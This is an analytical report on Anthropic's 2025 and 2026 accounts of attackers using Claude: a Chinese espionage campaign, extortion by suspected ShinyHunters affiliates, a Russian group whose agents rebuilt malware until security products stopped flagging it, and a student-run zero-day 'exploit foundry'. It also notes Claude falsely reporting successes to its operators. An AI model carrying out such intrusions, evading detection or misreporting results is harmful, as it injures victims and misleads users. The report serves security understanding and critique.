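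Anthropic has not published an error rate, so it is hard to say how much Claude's errors hindered the attackers. If half of its reports were wrong, the operator would have had to do a lot of checking and would have saved less labour, but if only one in twenty was wrong, a quick test of each password might have been enough. The review times in the two examples suggest that checking was quick, but Anthropic may have chosen cases that went well.

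Graham testified to the House Committee on Homeland Security that the attack still needed a human at several points to progress and that it produced no fundamentally new techniques. Critics had already emphasized the lack of new techniques.

### Familiar tools and few successes

The security researcher Kevin Beaumont said in Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) that "the threat actors aren't inventing something new here." Other researchers compared AI to Metasploit, a decades-old hacking toolkit that was useful but didn't make hackers much more capable. Anthropic itself wrote in the full report that the operation relied "overwhelmingly" on open-source security-testing software.

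Anthropic considers the campaign new because of who operated the tools. A person using Metasploit has to choose each next step, whereas Claude chose many of the steps for GTG-1002. Guru and colleagues returned to this point in their study of banned accounts, attributing the group's danger to the way it linked techniques together. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, although it used 30 techniques and dozens of medium-risk actors used at least as many. Anthropic designed the score, so the result helps explain the company's view but doesn't test it.

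Beaumont's objection is correct about the tools but doesn't refute the claim about automation. He also expected that existing detections would "most likely" work against open-source tools, in which case defenders would not need to change much. Anthropic has not disclosed whether any victims noticed the intrusions themselves, so nobody outside the company and its partners can tell whether he was right.

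Ars Technica also asked how useful the automation was if so few of the attacks succeeded, and whether more traditional methods would have worked better. Four successes in thirty attempts would be a poor result if each attempt had taken a skilled team several weeks, but a better one if each took an operator an hour or two of attention. A spy agency may also be satisfied with a few valuable victims. Some of the attacks may have failed because Anthropic interrupted the campaign before they could finish. Anthropic has good evidence that Claude saved labour, but without a comparison with a human team attacking the same organisations, it has no evidence that Claude made any single attack more likely to succeed.

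### Doubts about the autonomy

The 90 percent figure is the share of the work that Claude did, not how often it succeeded or obeyed. Claude could do 90 percent of the tasks and still fail against most of its targets, as it apparently did. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, misread the figure when he asked Ars Technica why the models "give these attackers what they want 90% of the time". He did not believe that attackers could get so much out of models that frustrated everyone else, but these attackers had invested in a framework that most chatbot users don't have.

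Other evidence from 2025 made this degree of automation plausible. CyberScoop mentioned a similar framework, built by researchers at New York University, that used a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. At the December hearing, the investor and former security chief Michael Coates cited a new Stanford study in which an AI agent outperformed nine of ten professional testers on a live network. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that the same way of working had spread to every class of actor it investigated, which makes the general doubt that an AI agent could carry out a long chain of hacking tasks harder to sustain.

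Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, raised a more careful objection. She credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but wrote that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had sped up compared with standard tools, where the model had made things up, how often humans had intervened or how reliable the results were. She asked for prompts, code samples and failures.

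Anthropic has answered part of Easterly's objection. The full report, which was already out when Easterly wrote, gives the approval points and the two examples with working times, and Graham's testimony clarified what the percentage covers. Anthropic has good reasons to withhold prompts and attack code, which other criminals could reuse. But the objection still stands on the error rate, the number of interventions for each target and the method behind the estimate, any of which Anthropic could publish without helping attackers.

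### Anthropic's motives

Some critics thought Anthropic was advertising. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) quoted the security researcher Daniel Card, who called the report "marketing guff". *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued that AI companies sometimes promote their products by stressing the harm those products can do.

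Others suspected a political purpose. Senator Chris Murphy responded to the report by calling for AI regulation to be made a national priority. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning regulation shaped to favour an established company over its competitors. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reported the exchange. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had made the same accusation against Anthropic in October, before the report appeared.

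Anthropic has interests in the matter. It sells AI to defenders, and in the report it advised security teams to experiment with AI for defence. Graham used the case in Congress to argue for government testing of models and for limits on chip exports to China. LeCun, who worked for a competitor, also had interests in the matter.

A motive to exaggerate doesn't show that Anthropic did so. The report also includes details that reflect badly on the company, such as the misuse of its own product and the false results the model gave its users. Graham repeated the main claims under oath. The suspicion is more useful as a reason to judge Anthropic's broad conclusions separately from its findings. Anthropic found that Claude carried out most of the technical steps in one campaign, but its statement that "a fundamental change has occurred in cybersecurity" is an interpretation that one case could not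 establish.

The objection would matter less if someone outside Anthropic had confirmed the case. Nearly every technique in MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in the ATT&CK catalogue, rests on a single source, apparently Anthropic's own report, so the entry offers little independent confirmation. MITRE is also more cautious than Anthropic about the attackers, describing them as having a "likely China nexus". None of these accounts mentions a victim who has come forward publicly.

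Toby Murray argued in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that defenders should prepare for AI-enabled attacks whatever the details of this campaign. This is sensible advice for a security team, which has to plan for what attackers may do next, but it leaves open how much the case proves.

### The missing indicators

The most common complaint was that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which security companies usually publish with such cases. "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report," Beaumont wrote, according to CyberScoop. He suspected that Anthropic had left the indicators out to avoid being challenged on them. A consultant quoted by The Stack called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and received no answer.

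Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but had not wanted to make them public. Graham later testified that the recipients included other leading AI developers. Private sharing can protect many people if the recipients run large networks or security products, and it avoids telling the attackers which of their traces Anthropic has found. But organisations that did not receive the indicators could not check whether GTG-1002 had been in their networks. Independent researchers could not compare the group's infrastructure with that of known Chinese hackers, so the attribution remained untested.

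In September 2026, Anthropic published indicators for several of its new cases, including those of a Russian espionage group and suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters, so outsiders can now look for traces of these attackers. This answers the complaint as a general criticism of Anthropic's reporting. But the new indicators belong to different attackers, so outsiders still cannot check the 2025 report's evidence for GTG-1002.

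## September 2026: data theft and extortion by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a name data thieves have gone by since 2020, used Claude inside their victims' networks and demanded payment for keeping stolen data private. Of the September 2026 cases, this one most resembles the 2025 case in which the extortionist GTG-2002 did the same to 17 organisations. The suspected affiliates reached many more organisations, largely by breaking into software suppliers that held other companies' data.

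### A name that several groups share

Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) called ShinyHunters one of the most prolific cybercrime enterprises of recent months. According to *Gotta Breach 'Em All! The Journey Of ShinyHunters*, a history the security company Sekoia published in October 2026, ShinyHunters is now a brand that several distinct clusters of criminals use, not a fixed gang. This helps explain how ShinyHunters has outlasted arrests, forum seizures and the conviction of its founders.

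Google's security company Mandiant also tracks ShinyHunters-style attacks under several labels, The Hacker News (2026) reported in January. The attackers phone employees and direct them to fake login pages that collect their passwords and login codes. Extortion sometimes follows months later. According to Google, the extortionists call or email the victim's staff, demand bitcoin within 72 hours and consistently claim to be ShinyHunters.

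Anthropic found a similar arrangement among several clusters that it tracks together as GTG-50014, whose operators it suspects are ShinyHunters affiliates. The clusters had their own tools and ways of working, but Anthropic concluded from their approaches and objectives that they were "part of the same overall operation". It does not explain what connects them to ShinyHunters. Many extortion groups steal passwords, empty databases and demand payment, so a shared approach is weak evidence of a shared organisation. If Sekoia is right about the brand, an affiliate may be little more than someone who works under the ShinyHunters name.

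The Hacker News' *Claude Used to Automate Exploitation and Data Theft Across Multiple Victims* (2026) uses the label GTG-50014 for a single French-speaking operator and lists another affiliate separately, but Anthropic uses the label for both. Anthropic doesn't say how many operators there were. It also writes "the actor" for what seem to be different people, so it is often unclear which affiliate carried out which intrusion.

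### From exposed credentials to payment

Most of the intrusions began with a stolen or exposed credential, such as a password, an API key or a token. A service uses a token to recognize a user or program that has already logged in, so anyone who has the token can often get in without a password. Developers sometimes accidentally leave credentials in the apps and code they publish.

The French-speaking operator, who used the alias frkoo among others, searched for these mistakes in bulk. Ten rented cloud computers downloaded 1.8 million different Android apps, unpacked them and searched them for credentials. The system sorted the credentials that worked into more than 100 types and sent them to a Telegram group. A second system gathered stolen tokens for GitHub, a site where developers store code. Anthropic says the two systems supplied the first access for most of the confirmed breaches associated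 with frkoo, but does not say how many breaches that was. The affiliates also scanned for weak systems and tricked employees by phone and email.

The 1.8 million apps figure is a poor measure of what AI contributed, because searching files for text that looks like a key is ordinary automation, and frkoo used an existing scanning tool for it. Anthropic acknowledges that criminals were searching the internet for ways into networks before AI.

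AI made a clearer difference once the attackers had a working credential. They tested credentials in batches and graded them by resale value. They then used one credential to find others inside the same company, usually going straight to databases of customer information. Anthropic says this work often resembled vibe hacking. The operator might set out to retrieve data with a certain credential, and very often may not have understood the victim's system at all. Without AI, a criminal with working credentials for hundreds of companies would need to learn how each company arranges its data, or hire people to do it.

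The attackers copied the data out through several channels, including consumer cloud storage and Telegram, and kept it in collections for reuse and sale. They also created new credentials inside victims' accounts, which let them return after victims replaced the stolen ones.

Besides extorting victims, the affiliates sold data and access and stole money directly. frkoo ran an online shop for stolen payment cards, with a map of the cardholders' addresses, on a domain that imitated the French national police. Anthropic believes the police name was branding and not a trap for victims. Another attacker claimed to have collected bug bounties (payments for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies the attacker had broken into and extorted.

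frkoo carelessly left a server address, Telegram credentials and a hardcoded password exposed. Similar mistakes by app developers had supplied the keys.

### The main intrusions

Anthropic calls the breach of a technology provider one of the more serious breaches. The attackers took more than a terabyte of data, including hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers and millions of payment card records. They then posted the data on a public website to pressure the company into paying. Anthropic presents all of this as its own finding and does not say whether the company paid.

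The attackers got into an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records. Anthropic does not say that they copied the records.

The attackers who targeted an energy company claimed they could remotely control the charging current of electric-vehicle chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic reports only the claim and describes no case in which they did so. Extortionists have reason to exaggerate such threats. The attackers may also have been mistaken, since Claude had falsely reported success to Chinese spies in 2025.

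The first of the two supplier breaches hit a software-as-a-service company, which hosts software and data for its customers. The attackers extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of those customers. In about 34 hours, they also copied more than 2,100 sets of tokens for Azure AD, Microsoft's service for managing logins. The tokens belonged to more than 40 corporate tenants, the separate areas that organisations have in Microsoft's cloud. Attackers could use such tokens to get into other systems at those organisations, but Anthropic doesn't say whether they did.

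In the second supplier breach, the attackers exploited a flaw in the company's web software to get in and took data from thousands of customer organisations. Claude helped them understand the supplier's programming interfaces, create high-privilege tokens and build tools to export data from many customers at once.

This breach resembles a publicly reported attack on the Canvas learning platform. In May 2026, ShinyHunters threatened to leak data from nearly 9,000 educational institutions that used Canvas (Krebs on Security, 2026). According to the security firm Arete, Canvas's owner, Instructure, confirmed an intrusion and announced a settlement with the attackers, who had reportedly exploited cross-site scripting flaws. Anthropic names the same type of flaw, but it is common and Anthropic does not name the supplier in its case, so the match is only a guess. If the match is correct, the victim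 has confirmed the break-in, but Claude's part in it remains unconfirmed.

No victim appears to have publicly confirmed any of the other intrusions. Anthropic says it worked with victims to deal with the threat, so at least some of them know about the intrusions.

ShinyHunters' record elsewhere is a reason to distrust anything that depends on the attackers' word. Sekoia found that the group's published figures had repeatedly exceeded what victims later confirmed. SOCRadar's *Charter Data Breach* (2026) reports that ShinyHunters claimed 42 million records from the American telecommunications company Charter, while the breach-tracking service Have I Been Pwned counted 4.9 million unique email addresses. The gap does not prove the claim false, because one customer can have several records and some records may have no email address. Infosecurity Magazine's *ReliaQuest Rejects Compromise Claims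 After ShinyHunters Incident* describes a more direct dispute, in which the security company ReliaQuest said that the attackers had "view only" access and had reached no customer data.

Anthropic gives the figures of roughly 200 and "thousands" of customers as findings, without attributing them to the attackers, but does not explain how it counted them. If the figures came from Claude's summaries of what it had copied, they could be too high.

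### How fast the attackers worked

In one intrusion, attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full administrative control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Another intrusion, at an enterprise software company, took hours from first access to bulk data theft.

Anthropic gives no times for similar attacks without AI, so it is unclear how much Claude sped up this one. The three hours may reflect Claude's skill, or a token with far more privileges than its owner needed. The 2,100 sets of tokens are also weaker evidence of speed than they seem, because they came from a session store, a database that keeps many users' logins in one place. The attackers did not have to steal them one at a time or break into 40 companies separately.

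Immediately after describing the token theft in the first supplier breach, Anthropic wrote that AI agents "performed nearly all of the work". CyberScoop took this to mean the token theft, while Shao (2026), in *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking*, took it to mean the extraction of data from 200 customers. Anthropic gave no percentage or method for the claim, though it gave at least a percentage for the Chinese campaign of 2025. The second supplier breach affected far more organisations. Anthropic says Claude sped up reconnaissance and enabled the theft in that breach, but does not say how much of the work it did. The number of organisations affected is therefore a poor guide to how much the AI did alone.

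### Compared with the extortion of 17 organisations

In both years, Claude explored unfamiliar networks, found credentials and extracted data on the orders of people who had chosen extortion as the goal. The 2026 attackers seem to have built more infrastructure for their intrusions than GTG-2002 did, with separate systems for collecting credentials, testing them and storing what they stole.

GTG-2002 looked for victims by scanning VPN gateways for weaknesses, while most of the 2026 intrusions started from leaked or lost credentials. Both methods are opportunistic, because the attacker finds a way in before choosing a victim. The larger change is that the 2026 attackers reached organisations through their suppliers, without having to test the organisations' own defences.

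Claude had a more prominent role in extortion in 2025. Anthropic doesn't describe Claude setting ransoms or writing threats for the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, and gives no ransom amounts. The affiliates applied pressure by publishing stolen material and warning suppliers that their customers' data would leak too. The ShinyHunters name probably helps as well, since victims who have read about earlier leaks need less persuading than they would from an unknown group.

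Comparing 17 organisations with 200 or several thousand would be misleading, because the 17 were separate targets and the larger numbers count customers of two breached companies. Anthropic describes about nine organisations that the affiliates entered directly, which is fewer than 17, but some of these may be the same company described twice, and Anthropic gives no total for the group. GTG-2002 also seems to have been one person, while an unknown number of people worked as GTG-50014, so the published figures cannot show whether each attacker broke into more organisations in 2026.

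### Why one supplier is worth so much

Suppose an attacker needs ten hours to break into an average company, or 2,000 hours for 200 companies. Breaking into a much better defended supplier that serves all 200 might take 100 hours, and extracting each customer's data another hour, for a total of 300. If the supplier had 3,000 customers, extraction would take 3,000 hours, and a tool that exports every customer's data in one run would save nearly all of that time. Claude helped build such tools in the second supplier breach.

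The supplier also has trouble refusing to pay, because a leak would harm its customers as well as itself. Attackers can use the stolen data to get into the customers' own systems. A customer can do little about the original breach, however well it protects its own network. But the attackers get only what the supplier holds, so losing data this way is usually less serious than having an intruder throughout the company.

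A supplier breach affecting 200 customers was already possible without an AI agent doing nearly all the work. In August 2025, attackers stole tokens from Salesloft Drift, a sales chat service, and used them to take data from companies that kept customer records with Salesforce. CyberScoop reported that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected, and Google dated the campaign from 8 August to at least 18 August. Drift was itself an AI product, but the attackers used it to gain access, not to help carry out the attack, and Google attributed the thefts to the stolen tokens. Customers of one supplier usually store their data in the same format, so an ordinary script can often copy it from all of them. AI probably helps most with the parts that differ, such as learning how an unfamiliar supplier's systems work.

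### Cheaper attacks and less valuable targets

Shao, writing for Fortune, concluded from Anthropic's report that AI agents could make more companies worth attacking. Successful attacks used to take so much effort that skilled hackers concentrated on the most valuable targets. If AI agents do most of the work, an attacker loses little by trying a less obvious company. Shao applied the same reasoning to fraud, where a Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating personas and had little need to choose its victims carefully.

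An attack is profitable on average if the chance of payment multiplied by the size of the payment is greater than the cost. If one attack in twenty brings in money and each costs $5,000 in labour and equipment, the attacker needs victims who can pay more than $100,000. If AI cuts the cost to $500, that threshold falls to $10,000. Small companies far outnumber large ones, so even a modest fall in cost could add many targets.

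Much of this argument is Shao's own. Anthropic comes closest to it when it writes that "everything connected to the internet is a potential target for exploitation". Its reason is that AI can make sense of obscure systems, whose obscurity used to give them some protection. This also reduces the effort an attack takes, which would matter most for companies with unusual systems and little money to secure them. Sekoia's history supports the general idea that effort guides the choice of victims, since it found that ShinyHunters' targets changed each year according to which method of access was easiest to use on a large scale.

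The September cases are weak evidence for the prediction. An airline, an energy company and suppliers with hundreds or thousands of customers were attractive targets long before AI. The closest examples of less obvious victims are a nonprofit and a French retail chain, which one attacker compromised while using an AI key stolen from another victim. A wave of attacks on small firms could still have occurred without appearing in the report, if each attack was too ordinary to include.

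Even with AI, an extortionist has to negotiate, collect the money without being traced and risk arrest, and the effort and risk don't shrink much when the victim is small. Claude wrote ransom notes for GTG-2002, so AI can take over some of the persuasion, but extorting a hundred small firms still takes a hundred negotiations. Attacking a supplier that holds their data takes only one, with a company that has much more to lose. As attacks get easier, criminals may therefore attack more suppliers rather than more small firms, and many small firms would then lose their data without being targeted themselves.

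## September 2026: a Russian espionage group that automated its tools

GTG-20006, an espionage group with apparent links to the Russian state, broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and used that access to reach travellers connected with Ukraine. CyberScoop called this the most extensive of the hacking cases in the September 2026 report. Anthropic puts most emphasis on how the group maintained its malware. AI agents checked whether security products recognised the malware and, if so, rewrote it.

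### How firmly Anthropic links the group to Russia

Anthropic titled the case "Russian espionage" but was more careful about who was responsible, writing that its attribution was "consistent with public reporting linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard". Midnight Blizzard, also known as APT29 or Cozy Bear, is a hacking group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR. Anthropic gives no level of confidence and does not mention the SVR in its account of the case. It had been more definite about GTG-1002, the Chinese group of 2025.

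Anthropic's own evidence is that one operator, who uses the handle JackPoterz, speaks Russian and has methods and targets that fit Russian state espionage. The language is weak evidence, since millions of people outside Russia speak Russian, many of them in Ukraine. The targets are better evidence, because few others have as much reason as Russia to collect Ukrainian diplomats' email and military drone technology. But the targets do not show which Russian agency was involved, or whether the operators worked for it directly.

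Outside investigators disagreed about which agency was responsible. In July 2026, *DNS Poisoning Tactics Expand to Hospitality Wi-Fi*, by Capraro, Vaughn and colleagues for the security company ReliaQuest, gave the first public account of the hotel attacks. They found the methods similar to those of APT28, a group that works for Russian military intelligence. They did not attribute the attacks to APT28 because they had found no shared infrastructure or code, and they thought some details might indicate a less careful attacker.

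On 31 July, Microsoft (2026) acknowledged some of the same similarities but attributed the attacks to Storm-2945, which it considers part of Midnight Blizzard. It cited overlaps with another part of Midnight Blizzard in phishing methods, email extraction and choice of targets. The Record's *Russian hackers hijack hotel Wi-Fi networks to spy on travelers, Microsoft says* noted that the two assessments differ. Microsoft's is more specific, so Midnight Blizzard is more likely, but the evidence that the group is Russian is still stronger than the evidence linking it to any one agency.

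Some press coverage dropped the caution about attribution. A Reuters story carried by WDEZ described the group's methods as "consistent with" Midnight Blizzard's, but *Russian hackers used Claude AI to automate cyberattacks on Europe and Ukraine* (Kitson, 2026) stated as fact that Midnight Blizzard had used Claude.

### Ukraine, drones and a North African authority

Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations in the group's planning, reconnaissance and live operations. They included ministries, defence and intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Some may have appeared only in a plan, so CyberScoop overstated the finding when it wrote that the campaign "hit" more than 20. Anthropic also wrote that the group scanned the email and remote access systems of more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations. Those alone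 would exceed 20, so Anthropic's count probably excludes organisations that the group only scanned.

Anthropic does not give a total for successful break-ins, but it describes about 14 if none is counted twice. The group took email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, a military education institute and a regional intergovernmental body. It also copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. The rest are the three hotel Wi-Fi companies and a government technology authority in North Africa.

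The group took a recurring interest in military drones. It targeted a drone manufacturer and stole the complete software development kit for a drone vision system, the technology that lets a drone interpret what its cameras see. The spies then spent several days reverse-engineering the system and learned its design, its hardware parts, the suppliers it depended on and details of an unannounced product. Martin wrote that they used Claude for this analysis. Anthropic doesn't say so directly, but it probably knows about the analysis because Claude took part in it.

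The group also targeted individuals. It linked its own software to victims' WhatsApp accounts and exported conversations in Russian and Ukrainian, using a setting that kept victims from noticing that someone had read their messages. The targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. The group also found flaws in camera streaming services that gave it access to live pictures.

The theft in North Africa was the largest for which Anthropic gives a number of records. The group used stolen VPN credentials to enter the technology authority's network and took over its central account server. It copied more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on more than half a million companies. Anthropic calls this authority and a Southeast Asian maritime agency exceptions to the group's focus on Ukraine and drones, but does not explain why the group wanted their data. Anthropic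 also does not name the North African country, so outsiders cannot compare its account with public breach reports.

### How the agents reworked detected malware

Antivirus software often relies on signatures, which are patterns that identify a known malicious file. Once a security company has a sample of new malware, it can write a signature and send it to all its customers. The attacker then has to change the program until the signature no longer matches. Anthropic describes traditional espionage as a repetition of this cycle, in which the attacker has to put time and work into evading every good signature.

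GTG-20006's agents monitored whether security products detected the malware the group had deployed. When a product did, the agents kept altering and rebuilding the malware until nothing flagged it. The new version then went to temporary servers, ready for use against victims. This process didn't need a person to notice the problem and ask for help, unlike in August 2025, when Claude suggested new disguises to the extortionist GTG-2002 after antivirus software caught the old ones.

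Anthropic describes what the agents "were designed to" do but gives few results. It does not report how often the agents rebuilt the malware, how long rebuilding it took, or how many of the new versions escaped detection for long. The case is good evidence that a group built and used such a system, but weak evidence of how well it worked.

### Whether detection still costs the attacker anything

Anthropic concludes that "AI has inverted the cost back onto defenders". If a programmer needs two weeks to rework malware, a new signature protects customers for about two weeks. If agents can do it in an afternoon, the signature lasts only that long, and the security company has to produce another with as much work as before.

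Anthropic states this conclusion more strongly in some places than in others. At the start of its account, it writes that AI "threatens" defenders' ability to impose costs through "static detections alone", meaning detections based on what a file looks like. Later it writes that the cost has already shifted, but in the same paragraph it says that capable attackers can now "at least in theory" get past traditional detections faster than defenders can produce them. The first statement is the best supported, because the published evidence doesn't compare how fast the two sides work.

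Security products also look for suspicious behaviour, which is harder to change than a file's appearance. A program that steals passwords has to read them from somewhere, and one that survives a restart has to get Windows to launch it again. Rewriting the code does not help attackers much if the new version still has to do the same things. Microsoft's account of the hotel attacks lists alerts for both kinds of behaviour, but Microsoft sells the product that produces these alerts and does not report how many infections they stopped.

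Behavioural detection has limits too. Microsoft found that the developer of one of the group's programs had left comments in the code explaining each evasion choice and explicitly citing Microsoft's detection signatures. One of these choices was meant to avoid a behavioural detection. An agent that learns which action raised an alert can look for another way to do the same thing, although there are fewer ways to do that than to rewrite a file. The malware also blocked security updates, which requires no AI, so new signatures might never reach infected machines.

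The agents could respond only to detections they knew about. Anthropic doesn't explain how the agents monitored security products. If they tested the malware against copies of those products, they would not have learned that an analyst at a victim organisation was suspicious, or that Microsoft was studying the group. Microsoft noticed the attackers "rapidly iterating" on their main Windows program and still managed to publish a detailed analysis of it. But Microsoft dates the group's AI-assisted operations to February 2026 and the hotel attacks to early May, so the group had months to work before anyone exposed it.

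Much of the group's spying did not depend on malware. It got into email accounts mainly by tricking people into approving a login on a genuine Microsoft page, which gave it a valid token. The North African theft began with stolen credentials. Signatures for malicious files would not have stopped either, however quickly security companies produced them. Other defences would have helped, and an attacker cannot get around them by rebuilding a program. Capraro and colleagues recommend disabling the login method that the attackers abused, which few organisations need. They also say that an always-on VPN that carries all of a device's traffic stops the hotel attack, because the hotel's equipment can no longer redirect the traffic.

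An earlier case offers some evidence that AI leaves other signs of an attack in place. Microsoft (2025) described a phishing campaign whose code the attackers had disguised, apparently with AI. Microsoft's filters blocked it by analysing its infrastructure, behaviour and message context, which the company said "remain largely unaffected by an attacker's use of AI". It added that AI often leaves new traces that defenders can look for. GTG-20006 went further by also automating its infrastructure, using AI workflows to register web addresses and set up servers. Blocking an address would therefore also disrupt this group less than it once did.

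So Anthropic's claim holds for signatures, if the system worked as designed, but not for detection in general. The group also depended on access to a capable model. Anthropic blocked the group's accounts and informed state authorities and industry partners, according to The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine* (2026). The ban would have stopped the system from reworking malware, at least until the group connected it to another model.

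### What ran without a human, and what the operators directed

Anthropic uses GTG-20006 as an example of AI's growing autonomy, but also writes that a human made "each individual targeting decision". Both statements are accurate because they refer to different parts of the operation. Inside victims' networks, Claude ran commands, collected credentials and moved between machines under the operators' direction, while the work surrounding the intrusions was more automatic.

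Scheduled jobs renewed stolen access tokens and copied files from victims' cloud storage, both without human involvement. Agents reworked the malware. In the phishing operations, AI workflows prepared the web addresses and servers, sent the emails and watched for successful infections. People stepped in mainly to refine the "skills" (reusable instructions for Claude Code) that drove these workflows.

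A short script on a timer can renew a token without a human or an AI making decisions, and Anthropic does not say whether Claude ran these jobs or only wrote the code for them. Reworking malware takes more judgement, since the agent has to work out which part of the program led to its detection. This makes it a better example of autonomy, although the scheduled jobs may have yielded more stolen data.

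In the hotel attacks, any guest who connected to a compromised network had their traffic sent to the group's servers, so the operators cannot have chosen every person they affected. Capraro and colleagues saw such traffic from employees of banks, law firms, healthcare organisations, energy companies and retailers. The operators probably chose the Wi-Fi companies first and later decided which guests to pursue. According to Anthropic, they narrowed their targeting by combining guest information from hotel management systems with data from guests' devices, and were most interested in people connected with Ukraine, including officials and drone manufacturers.

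Anthropic also cites the group as evidence that campaigns against many victims no longer need many skilled operators, but the case is weak support for this. Anthropic refers to "one of the operators", so there were at least two, but it does not say how many. Microsoft found that the group's control panel could support several operators with individual accounts. If the group does belong to Midnight Blizzard, it also had experienced hackers before it had Claude. The case shows skilled spies saving labour, but it does not show that an unskilled person could match them.

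### What Microsoft's report confirms

Microsoft published its account of the hotel operation, which it calls CaptiveCrunch, six weeks before Anthropic's report. Microsoft's account confirms that attackers took control of Wi-Fi networks at hotels and similar venues in several countries, redirected guests to fake login pages and offered them malware disguised as software updates. It also confirms that the malware blocked updates to security software.

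Two details suggest that Microsoft and Anthropic were describing the same group. In July, Microsoft did not know how the attackers had got into the Wi-Fi networks, but it suspected access to a shared service because the networks had similar equipment and management systems. Anthropic found that the group had compromised Wi-Fi vendors, which fits this suspicion. Anthropic's list of the group's malware also includes a program with nearly the same name as the cloud synchronisation service that Microsoft's main sample was disguised as.

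Microsoft's evidence is weaker on the use of AI. The company observed the attackers using AI for "a significant portion of these operations" but did not name Claude or say which tasks the AI performed. Its only published evidence is one program whose tidy style and full comments suggested AI-assisted coding. Microsoft also thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with the investigation, so its statement about AI may depend partly on Anthropic's own findings. The thanks to OpenAI could mean that the group used OpenAI's models too, but Microsoft does not say so.

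Anthropic is the only original source for the automatic reworking of malware, the drone manufacturers, the WhatsApp takeovers, the camera feeds, the theft in North Africa and the iPhone malware. Microsoft's account covers none of these, although the rapid changes Microsoft saw are compatible with automatic reworking. It does mention signs that the attackers were targeting Android phones.

Capraro and colleagues provide more independent evidence for the hotel attacks. They published before both companies and based their account on compromised networks they found in several American cities, India and Saudi Arabia. They did not discuss whether the attackers used AI. Anthropic and Microsoft have both released indicators of compromise, so other security companies can test whether the two accounts describe the same activity. It is much harder to test how Claude and its operators divided the work,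 because the best record is in Anthropic's own logs.

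## September 2026: Chinese students searching for new software flaws

GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators that included at least two undergraduates, used Claude to look for software flaws unknown to the products' makers. Anthropic argues that hackers used to be short of working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and of people skilled enough to use them. It says several threat actors have now set up "exploit foundries", in which Claude looks for flaws and writes exploits around the clock. It describes only GTG-10007's foundry in detail.

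### The operators and the question of state direction

The operators probably live in Changsha, in China's Hunan province. Two of them were undergraduates studying computer and communication engineering at a university in the province. One had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing at another, QiAnXin, for a job in offensive cyber operations. Anthropic does not say how many operators there were or what the others did for a living. CyberScoop wrote that two undergraduates ran the foundry, but Anthropic's report does not say that.

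Anthropic calls the operation espionage and says the group collected material in line with "state intelligence priorities", which The Hacker News took to mean Beijing's. Anthropic called GTG-1002 state-sponsored, but it does not call GTG-10007 that or say that any agency gave the group orders or money.

The group gathered military doctrine, regional defence news and American military contract notices, and delivered summaries through a "distribution portal". This material is the best sign of an official customer, because few private buyers would want all of it. The portal suggests that the operators had readers other than themselves, but Anthropic does not identify any.

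The operators' student status is not evidence against a state link. APT40, a Chinese state hacking group, used hacking contests at Hainan University to recruit hackers and find software flaws, according to SentinelOne's *LABScon24 Replay*, a conference talk. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, describes Chinese cyber operations as increasingly the work of private-sector proxies. QiAnXin also has government ties. In *Sleight of hand*, a study of how China collects software flaws, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) found that the company runs a centre for cooperation between the military and civilian industry and receives flaw reports from a national database.

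These ties are stronger evidence about the company than about a student who applied to work there, because an internship and a job interview are ordinary steps for someone entering the security industry. The published evidence is consistent with the students working for an agency, hoping to sell to one, or building up experience to show employers.

The Chinese state could also benefit from the group's discoveries without having ordered the search. Since September 2021, companies doing business in China have had to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within 48 hours of finding them. Cary and Del Rosso traced how such reports can reach an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. If one of the students had told a manufacturer about a flaw, the Ministry of State Security might have learned of it before a fix existed. But Anthropic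 found that finished exploits went into an operator's private collection, and its report does not mention anyone passing them on.

### Propose, test, try again

A zero-day is a software flaw that its maker does not know about and so has not fixed. GTG-10007 mainly looked for zero-days in a major security product that organisations install to detect intrusions. It also looked in network and security appliances, a category that includes firewalls and VPN gateways. Many of these devices can be reached from the internet, so a flaw in one can give an attacker a way in. According to Google, attackers continued to target such appliances heavily in 2025, and Chinese espionage groups used more zero-days that year than any other state's groups did.

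Manufacturers usually sell these products without their source code, so Claude used a decompiler, a program that turns finished software back into readable code. An agent surveyed the software, followed the connections between its parts and suggested where it might be vulnerable. It compared each idea with published examples and a knowledge base it had built from earlier work. Then it wrote an exploit and ran it against a copy of the product in the group's own lab. If the exploit failed, the agent revised it and tried again until it worked. In some searches, several agents examined different components at the same time, with instructions to require evidence for their findings.

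The lab test probably made it practical to leave this work to Claude, despite the false successes it had reported to GTG-1002. The agent can check whether an exploit works by running it on the lab copy, and a failed attempt uses only computing time and doesn't alert a victim. An exploit that works in the lab may still fail elsewhere, because a real organisation may configure the product differently or have other defences around it.

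### How many zero-days

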